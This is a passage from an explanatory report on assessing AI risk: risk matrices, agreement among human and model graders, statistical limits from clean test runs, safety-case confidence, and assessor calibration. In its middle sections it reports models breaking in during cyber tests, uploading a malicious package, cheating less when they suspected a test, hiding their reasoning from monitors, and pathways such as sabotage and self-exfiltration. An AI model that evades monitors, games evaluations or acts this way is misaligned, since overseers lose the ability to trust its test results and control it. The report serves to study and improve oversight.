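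Cox also worked out which colorings avoid the worst errors. He required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small change never turn green straight into red, and that risks of equal size get the same color as far as possible. Only one coloring of a three-by-three grid meets all three requirements. The top right cell is red, the left column and the bottom row are green, and the other cells are yellow.

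This means that a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood row has to be green. That is reasonable if the row stops at one in a million, but if the row is called "unlikely" and runs up to 20%, a one-in-six chance of catastrophe is also green. Britain's weather service colors some of the bottom row yellow instead. Taggart and Wilke object that, taken literally, this would mean a permanent warning, since there is always some small chance of severe weather. An assessor of AI risks can avoid both problems by giving the likelihood rows numeric limits and making the lowest row very narrow.

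Defenders of matrices reply that the errors matter less in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this with Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, which is the condition Cox's argument depends on, yet every infection the matrix rated medium was a larger risk than those it rated low. They found a reversal only after adding invented data points that fitted the trend. However, they also found that the "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them, and Cox also recommended using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them.

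Another argument for matrices, made in the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, is that they give a quick picture of the most significant issues. Many practitioners also value the discussion that filling one in requires. Those benefits go mostly to the people who build the matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always easier to understand than a paragraph of text. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, members of the public who used an ordinary matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. One cause is that each step on the axes multiplied the likelihood by five, which the usual labels from 1 to 5 do not show. Labelling the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead helped people read the matrix.

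Taggart and Wilke keep the matrix but change how forecasters fill it in. Suppose the severity levels don't overlap, a forecaster gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each, and the service warns only when some cell reaches 10%. The service issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet it would warn if the forecast were an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. In Taggart and Wilke's version the levels overlap, so that "moderate or worse" includes everything above it, and the forecaster gives a probability for every level. The final warning is the highest one in any of the chosen cells.

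### How far experts agree on software flaws

A well-defined scale still needs raters who use it the same way. Computer security offers unusually good evidence on this because analysts around the world rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the victim has to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical".

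Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, with an average of six and a half years' experience with the system, to score four flaws each. On every flaw the researchers examined, participants split roughly 60 to 40 on whether an attack could affect anything beyond the flawed component. For one very common flaw, in which an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, 58% thought the victim had to do something for the attack to work, and most of the rest disagreed. The official guide says that visiting the page counts as doing something.

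Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two that were new to them, and 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down, so the participants had not generally become stricter or more lenient, and much of the change looks like noise.

The study probably overstates the usual level of disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked flaws and questions that experts found contentious. But Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws in their earlier study at random, and still found that 38% of ratings fell in a different band from the one in the US national database.

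Experience didn't help in Wunder and colleagues' study. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, though about 30% of all participants had never read them. This suggests putting the anchors on the form where raters enter their answers. The results are discouraging for AI because CVSS breaks severity into eight fairly factual questions, while an assessor rating a model's behavior often has only a label and a paragraph of guidance.

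### How far people and models agree on AI behavior

Studies of AI behavior usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), three PhD researchers sorted 50 model responses into three tiers and reached a kappa of 0.95. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who judged whether a response broke a particular rule reached 0.76. So raters do not always agree more on a yes-or-no question than on a graded one. Clear rules and rater training may matter more than the number of categories.

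*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which tests how a mandate to make profits affects models' conduct, shows how much the measured agreement between raters depends on how researchers count disagreements. Two people graded the same 100 cases and gave identical grades in 76 of them, for a kappa of 0.56. When near misses earned partial credit, kappa rose to 0.81, because the raters usually chose neighboring levels when they disagreed. These small disagreements can still matter. If a company delays a release at "high" but not at "moderate", a disagreement between those two levels determines whether the release goes ahead.

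Automated audits produce far more transcripts than people can read, so language models do most of the grading. They often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappa between model and human was 0.71, close to the kappa between humans. An average like this can hide large differences in how well the model agrees with each rater. The panel of models in *The Profit Alignment Problem* had a kappa of 0.82 with one human rater and 0.55 with the other, so it mostly reproduced one person's view of the scale. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, the model graders tended to accept definite answers with caveats, where the human raters wanted the model being graded to ask for clarification or decline to answer.

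Correlations can make agreement look better than it is. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. But a rank correlation measures only whether the grader puts transcripts in the same order as people do. A grader that scored every transcript one point too low would have a perfect correlation, yet every 7 would become a 6 and drop out of the main result. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, which is more reassuring about blatant cases than about those near the threshold. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the grading instructions by studying the top two models' mistakes, which probably raised those models' correlations.

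*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a similar gap with 50 human raters and 50 scenarios, chosen to include many borderline cases. The correlation between human and model scores was 0.84, but humans and the model gave the same verdict (pass, fail or borderline) in only 70% of scenarios. Even when they agreed on the verdict, they often gave different reasons, which matters if a developer uses the reasons to decide what to fix.

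Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of safety reasoning for robots and other physical agents, two models scored the severity of hazards from 1 to 10 with a rank correlation of 0.94. People who saw 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels agreed with the models' order in 28 of them. This supports the ranking, but half the pairs were two or three levels apart and should be easy to order. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of leading models agreed closely with the scale overall, but the models shared a blind spot for chains of actions that grow more severe step by step. Adding more models to the panel would not have exposed the error, so the paper uses a fixed set of rules alongside the panel.

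Asking the same model again doesn't expose such errors either. When Gupta and colleagues had models score each transcript five times, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. Consistent scoring makes results easier to reproduce, but the model may be making the same mistake each time.

Most of these studies measure agreement about how a model behaved. Raters are likely to agree less about how much harm would follow, because they also have to imagine the setting.

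### Reporting the spread

Suppose ten raters judge the worst plausible result of the password habit on a five-level scale. Six choose "minor" (level 2), one chooses "moderate" (level 3) and three choose "critical" (level 5). The average is 3, so the reported severity would be "moderate", which only one rater chose. Reporting the counts takes one more line and shows readers that a substantial minority judged the result to be much worse.

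The assessor should then find out why the raters differ. Perhaps the three who chose "critical" assumed that the passwords open the payroll system, while the others assumed they open a shared calendar. In that case the definition of the outcome was incomplete, and the raters should rate again with a more complete one. If they still disagree, the report should give the counts and the reasons. It should list model graders' votes separately from people's, since several models with the same blind spot do not provide independent opinions.

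Counts are also useful for a large set of incidents because they show how rare the worst cases are, which an average would hide. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected real cases in which AI systems appeared to pursue goals covertly and scored them out of 9. It found 698 cases that scored 5 or more, of which one scored 8 and none scored 9.

Readers can easily mistake disagreement among raters for uncertainty about the outcome. If three in ten raters choose "critical", that does not mean there is a 30% chance of a critical outcome. To show the chance of each outcome, the assessor needs to give a separate probability for each severity level, in the form that Taggart and Wilke recommend. The table gives both the raters' choices and these probabilities for the password habit, again with invented numbers.

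| Severity level | Raters who chose it as the worst plausible result | Chance of an outcome at least this bad, per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6 of 10 | 20% |
| Moderate | 1 of 10 | 4% |
| Serious | 0 of 10 | 1% |
| Critical | 3 of 10 | 0.1% |

Every critical outcome is also at least serious, so the right-hand column cannot rise from one row to the next, and a reader who sees a rise has found a mistake. The column also preserves information that an average severity would lose. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with hiring software. Under a common legal rule, the software treats a group unfairly if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. In their example, the average ratio is 85%, but when the results vary more around that average, the chance of an unfair outcome grows by over 60%. In the studies of hiring tools they reviewed, 75%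 of the results included no estimate of how much they varied.

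## Working out how much confidence the evidence supports

Suppose the company whose office agent used stray passwords retrains the agent and sees no repeat of the behavior in 300 new tests. It wants to tell customers that the problem is fixed. The company can use a short calculation to work out how strongly 300 clean runs support that claim, but it also has to check whether the calculation applies to its tests.

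### When a behavior never appears

If the agent misuses a password with probability p in each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

For other large numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 cases in a million runs. The company would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the limit to one case in a million.

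The original agent misused passwords in 0.3% of runs. An agent with that rate would have a 41% chance of completing 300 runs without misusing one, so the clean result is weak evidence that the retraining had any effect. The company would need about 1,000 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The limit means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, at most one such test in 20 would come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 1%. To get a probability for the rate itself, the assessor needs a prior estimate. An assessor who starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would end up about 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. One who had good reason to expect the retraining to fail would be less sure.

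Serious behaviors can be far rarer than 1%. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of the cybersecurity tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins, or about two per 100,000 runs. A tester who made 300 such runs would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing no break-ins.

### What the limit leaves out

The formula treats the 300 runs as separate draws from the situations the agent will meet in use. If the company built ten mock offices and ran the agent 30 times in each, and the agent's behavior depends mainly on the office, the company has closer to ten observations than 300. The limit for ten clean observations is 26%. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more by running the agent once in each of 300 different offices than 30 times in each of ten.

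The company may also have missed some cases. If its graders catch a random half of all cases, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. Before Anthropic found its three break-ins, it could have calculated an upper limit of 2.1 per 100,000 from its apparently clean record, but with three cases the limit is 5.5 per 100,000.

Graders may not miss cases at random, either. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models and filters the resulting alerts. Mowshowitz reports that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true alerts. He worries that the lost alerts follow a pattern, which a model might learn to exploit. If they do, no simple correction to the limit would work.

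Capability tests can also underestimate a model, because later users may get more out of it than the testers did. Three hundred failed attempts at a cyberattack don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. As Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), test results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. An attacker can also keep trying, so even a low success rate per attempt may be enough for an attack to succeed eventually.

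A test also becomes saturated once models get nearly everything right, and it then cannot distinguish a model that has just mastered it from one that is far better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They also find that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it roughly triples in six months, so a reassuring result goes out of date quickly.

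Anthropic, whose older tests of research ability have saturated, also reports results on a test called CoBench. In it, a model tries to diagnose problems that came up inside Anthropic and have since been solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handled reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The 85% is a judgment call, but it lets readers see how far Model 2 is from the level Anthropic has in mind.

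### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks somebody is testing it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

If the same were true of the office agent, it would have suspected a test in 288 of the 300 runs. In the worst case, an agent that suspects a test always behaves well, so only the other 12 runs would be evidence about ordinary use. The limit for 12 clean runs is 22%.

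The truth may be much better than this worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. An experiment that Mowshowitz describes gives evidence for both possibilities. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores. When testers presented impossible coding tasks as a test for cheating, the trained model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for honesty. The same model before that training showed no significant change.

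Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions.

What a model writes about being tested is also uncertain evidence of what it has worked out, and a model that never mentions a test may still have recognized one. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 had clear evidence of being on the real internet and acted in a way consistent with knowing it. AISI found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the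 properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

An assessor can at least report separate counts for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and repeat some runs with the clues removed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 presents as a separate claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, with a discussion of evaluation awareness and realism. This is useful because reviewers can challenge that claim directly. If the evidence for it is weak, confidence in the rating should stay low no matter how many clean runs the company collects.

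### Arguments with several parts

Ratings of catastrophic risk rarely rest on a single count. A developer may instead present a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports smaller claims that together support a main one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how sure anyone could be of the main claim. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks.

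The claim they examined is that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. Three smaller claims support it:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of that.
- The company takes the model offline within one more day.

Each of these has a piece of evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for instance that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The argument also assumes that no time passes between the steps. That makes seven components, and the argument works only if all of them hold.

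The product method multiplies the probabilities of the components, which is correct if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. If every component has the same probability p and the target is 95%, the two calculations are:

Product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27%

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29%

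Either way, each component needs about 99.3%. Lower confidence in the components has a large effect on the total:

| Confidence in each of the seven components | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but summing the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of failing, however they are related. The method therefore gives a minimum level of confidence, provided that the estimates for the components are right.

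Barrett and colleagues also tried less favorable figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. The product method gave about 20% for the whole fragment. The other method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because they totaled more than 100%. That zero means only that the method guarantees no minimum level of confidence. They doubt that anybody could reach 99.3% for a claim such as whether executives would take a model offline at great cost to the company. A full safety case would have many more than seven components.

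Both methods also penalize thoroughness, because every step an author spells out adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow manual adjustments to make up for this, but Barrett and colleagues consider these ad hoc and subjective. More generally, in an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

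Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures for comparisons and attach little meaning to their absolute values, which seems right. In the example, better evidence that monitoring works could raise that step's figure from 60% to 90% and the overall figure from about 20% to 30%. Perfect evidence for the step already at 90% would add only about two points to the overall figure, so the company should work on its monitoring first.

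A high probability may also reflect what the assessor believed beforehand more than the evidence. If an assessor was 90% sure of a claim before a test and is 92% sure after it, the test added little, so Assurance 2.0 uses both figures. A second test helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure after one clean test. Repeating the same test would probably give the same result whether or not the claim is true, so the figure should barely change. A clean result on a different test would raise the figure to 89% if that test always comes out clean when the claim is true, but only half the time when it is false.

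A serious unresolved objection to a claim should stop the calculation altogether. Under Assurance 2.0, it leaves the claim, and everything that depends on it, unsupported. One such objection to the seven-day claim is that staff under pressure might not follow the emergency procedure. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to search for these objections, because developers writing a case for their own product have a motive to overlook them. They mention an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch.

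Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities with a Delphi procedure, in which the members of a panel give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The panel is normally made up of human experts, but this one had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each with one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

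Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then had it assess eight doubts about the cyber case. It estimated a 62% to 73% chance that each of seven would hold up, including the concern that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, a 19% chance. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

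As with model graders, such consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, and the weighting favors copies that stick to their answers whether or not those answers are right. Seven different doubts ended up within 11 points of each other, which may reflect the model's tendency to give moderate answers. Disagreement among the copies may be more informative. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

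### When claims share an assumption

Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment, which led to the published label "low", is much larger than the seven-day example. Anthropic defines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company. It also separates misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that somebody engineers. Natural misalignment may be known or unknown. The unknown kind may be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only under particular conditions. For each kind of natural misalignment, Anthropic breaks down the risk into the probability of the misalignment, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

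Mowshowitz goes through the eight claims that fill in this structure:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without being caught.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this than of claim 3.
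5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modeling, including the list of eight pathways, is sufficient.
8. The risk from engineered misalignment is low.

Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims fail if claim 1 is false. Nobody has seen pervasive misalignment, but this supports claim 3 only if models could not have hidden it. Claim 5 relies partly on the idea that a harmful model would reveal itself at least once before it succeeded. Anthropic also says it is concerned that it may be wrong about covert capabilities.

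Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 10% chance: the tests miss a severe misalignment, monitoring misses the model's harmful acts, and staff fail to stop the harm in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and that all three safeguards fail if it does. For each safeguard to keep its overall 10% chance of failure, it must fail 5.26% of the time when the model lacks these capabilities. The chance that all three fail is then:

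(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.0526³) ≈ 5.01%

The risk is 50 times higher, though an assessor who studied each safeguard separately would still find a 10% chance of failure. Even if covert capabilities gave each safeguard only a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all of them failing would be about 0.67%, nearly seven times the figure from multiplying their individual failure rates.

A common cause has the opposite effect on an argument that needs every part to hold, like the one about seven days. The chance that all three safeguards work is 73% if they are independent and 81% with the common cause, because failures that happen together leave more cases with no failure. Adding up the doubts gives a minimum of 70% in both cases. So before multiplying, an assessor has to ask whether one failure is enough to cause harm or several must happen together.

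Anthropic states its claims in words, but readers can still make the same mistake. "Very unlikely" misalignment combined with "somewhat likely" prevention sounds like two separate layers of protection. Mowshowitz objects that they are not separate, because if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has detected it, Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm.

Anthropic bases claim 1 on tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without visible text, omitting things from their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognize these tests. AISI's December findings include progress at reasoning without visible text, which weakens the case for claim 1 in newer models. Anthropic's rating covers the models of July 15, so the findings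 don't refute it, but Anthropic would need new evidence to make claim 1 about later models.

When an argument rests on a shared assumption, the assessor should first estimate how likely the assumption is to hold, then give one rating for if it holds and another for if it fails. In the invented example, there is a 5% chance that the model has covert capabilities, in which case the safeguards fail completely. If it lacks those capabilities, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.015%. Readers can then see that research on covert capabilities would do more to settle the rating than another study of the monitoring system.

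### Risks that nobody listed

These calculations cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Collman and colleagues raise this objection against the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five provides for assigning probabilities. Each framework lists dangers and the company's planned responses, which in their view amounts to treating any unlisted risk as small enough to ignore. Justifying that would take far more knowledge than the companies have.

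Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk, but it could not make that case for a capability it understood poorly. Collman and colleagues would accept a well-supported estimate that the risk is below some percentage. They want companies to publish and update their estimates, even when these are partly guesses. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure along with the levels at which it would stop.

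Collman and colleagues expect the objection that critics would dispute any number a company gave, and they answer that inviting such disputes is largely the point. A stronger objection is that a company has almost no evidence for a number covering risks it has not listed. NASA can test parts and study earlier flights, whereas a company that writes "2%" for dangers it has not imagined may lead readers to think it measured something. Barrett and colleagues' work supports this objection, because their methods gave no reliable figure even for seven listed components. A company can also allow for unknown risks without estimating them, by setting thresholds well short of the danger or choosing a more cautious label, as Anthropic did in August.

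This is a good reply to a demand for precise figures, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. Whoever sets a safety margin still has to judge how much the list might be missing. Companies also have some relevant data, because they can count how many of their serious surprises their earlier assessments didn't cover. For example, Anthropic's February assessment missed the platforms where its biological filters were not running. Mowshowitz adds that the August argument doesn't directly address the kind of cyber incident that led Anthropic to raise its rating.

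On claim 7, he also suggests that a company's answers for eight listed dangers are weak evidence about unlisted ones if it prepared the answers for those eight, just as a student's score is weak evidence of what they know if they saw the exam questions in advance. A reviewer could therefore draw up new pathways in private and check whether the existing safeguards would stop them. If the safeguards stopped all ten varied pathways, the upper limit on the share that would get through would still be 26%, as it was for ten clean mock offices.

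## Measuring and improving assessors' calibration

Many figures in a safety case are personal judgments, such as a 90% chance that staff would notice an attack within a day. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an assessor's 90% deserves trust, because when an event given a 90% chance doesn't happen, the assessor may have judged badly or been unlucky. A set of judgments with known outcomes provides much stronger evidence.

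### Scoring a set of judgments

Suppose an assessor makes ten claims about the office agent's next round of tests, giving each a 90% probability, and six turn out true. A well-calibrated assessor would have been right about nine times, so this one was overconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities were too close to 0 or 100%. Ten claims are enough to reveal overconfidence this large. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, six or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time. But eight or fewer would come true 26% of the time, so milder overconfidence would be hard to tell from bad luck.

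The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over all claims. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% to every claim scores 0.25.

All ten claims at 90%: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

All ten claims at 60%: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

By assigning 90% to every claim, the assessor scored worse than someone who assigned 50% to each. Nearly all of the penalty came from the four false claims, which each added 0.81 before averaging, compared with 0.01 for each true claim.

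An assessor who assigns 60% to each of ten claims, six of which are true, is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use those ratings to tell which claims are more likely to be true. Distinguishing true claims from false ones is a separate skill called discrimination. If the assessor instead assigns 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true, the calibration is still perfect and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 (lower is better).

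The Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = spread of outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

The spread is the share of claims that are true times the share that are false. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share of claims that are true at each stated probability and the share that are true overall. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the share of claims at that probability that are true.

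| Ten claims, six true | Spread | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| All at 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Five at 80%, five at 40% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

The spread depends on the questions, not on skill. If 99% of the claims on a list are true, anyone who assigns 99% to every claim scores about 0.01. A company that advertises a low Brier score should therefore also publish the score that a simple rule would have got on the same questions.

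### Canadian analysts and NATO officials

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. One analyst, for example, wrote that there was a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then established what had happened.

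The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The spread of outcomes was 0.240, as in the ten-claims example, but discrimination subtracted 0.182 and miscalibration added only 0.016. The miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy.

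About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Other forecasts had no number because the analyst had written "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes left both groups out of the main results, but the score stayed below 0.10 when either group was added back with rough assumed values.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. At four defense colleges, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged 30 to 40 statements each. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants thought were 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time. When participants were completely certain, they were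 wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of this knowledge.

The officials also tended to believe whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An assessor who asks experts for the chance that a safeguard works may therefore get a more reassuring answer than one who asks for the chance that it fails. An easy check is to put each version to half the panel and see whether the average answers add up to 100%.

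Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, but it can't be explained by whether people judged future events or present facts, or by whether they used words or numbers. Friedman's officials were even more overconfident about future events than about present facts, and they were overconfident in words as well as numbers. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32% of the time.

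The choice of questions probably matters more. The Canadian analysts wrote forecasts about regions they knew and could leave out questions that nobody could answer, while Friedman's officials had to take a general quiz. The Canadian researchers wrote in *Policy Options* that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, their follow-up with 2,013 scored forecasts, found underconfidence again and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' skill.

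Review and accountability are the other likely causes. A manager checked each Canadian forecast, colleagues often commented on it, and the analyst had to defend it to skeptical readers. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, and the only consequence was private feedback afterwards. Mandel and Barnes cite experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments were less overconfident. Regular scoring cannot explain the difference, because the Canadians had no systematic feedback on their accuracy either. Friedman warns that group discussion sometimes reduces individual biases and sometimes worsens them. A fair test would have the same people judge the same questions alone and again after review.

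AI assessments include both kinds of judgment. A quick staff survey resembles Friedman's quiz, while a risk report that colleagues and outsiders have challenged is more like the Canadian reports. However, the Canadian analysts had no say in policy and nothing to sell. A reviewer inside an AI company may be as keen to release the model as the assessor is, in which case there is little reason to expect review to make the assessment more cautious.

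### Training and correction

Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. Reading it took two minutes on average, and the group scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who had not seen it. Nearly all of the gain came from stating less extreme probabilities. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than someone who always says 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The same text would probably have worsened the Canadian analysts' calibration, because they were already too cautious, so an organization should measure its assessors' bias before trying to correct it.

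The Good Judgment Project, a research team's entry in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, offers better evidence on lasting effects. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where appropriate, and watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. It also included a quiz in which they estimated the probability that each of their answers was correct and then saw how they had done.

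| Group | Average stated probability | Share correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Everyone also received Brier scores as questions closed, so the table cannot show what training would do without feedback. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one, so practice alone did not help much. People who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate.

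These results apply only partly to AI ratings, because the organizers avoided questions where the chance seemed below 10% or above 90%, and a "very low" risk is far below 10%. Even these forecasters did badly at the extremes. Outcomes they called certain happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes they rated 95% likely, which happened 90% of the time.

Another remedy is to correct the numbers afterwards. Because the Canadian analysts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes made every probability p more extreme with a standard formula:

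adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a = 2.2

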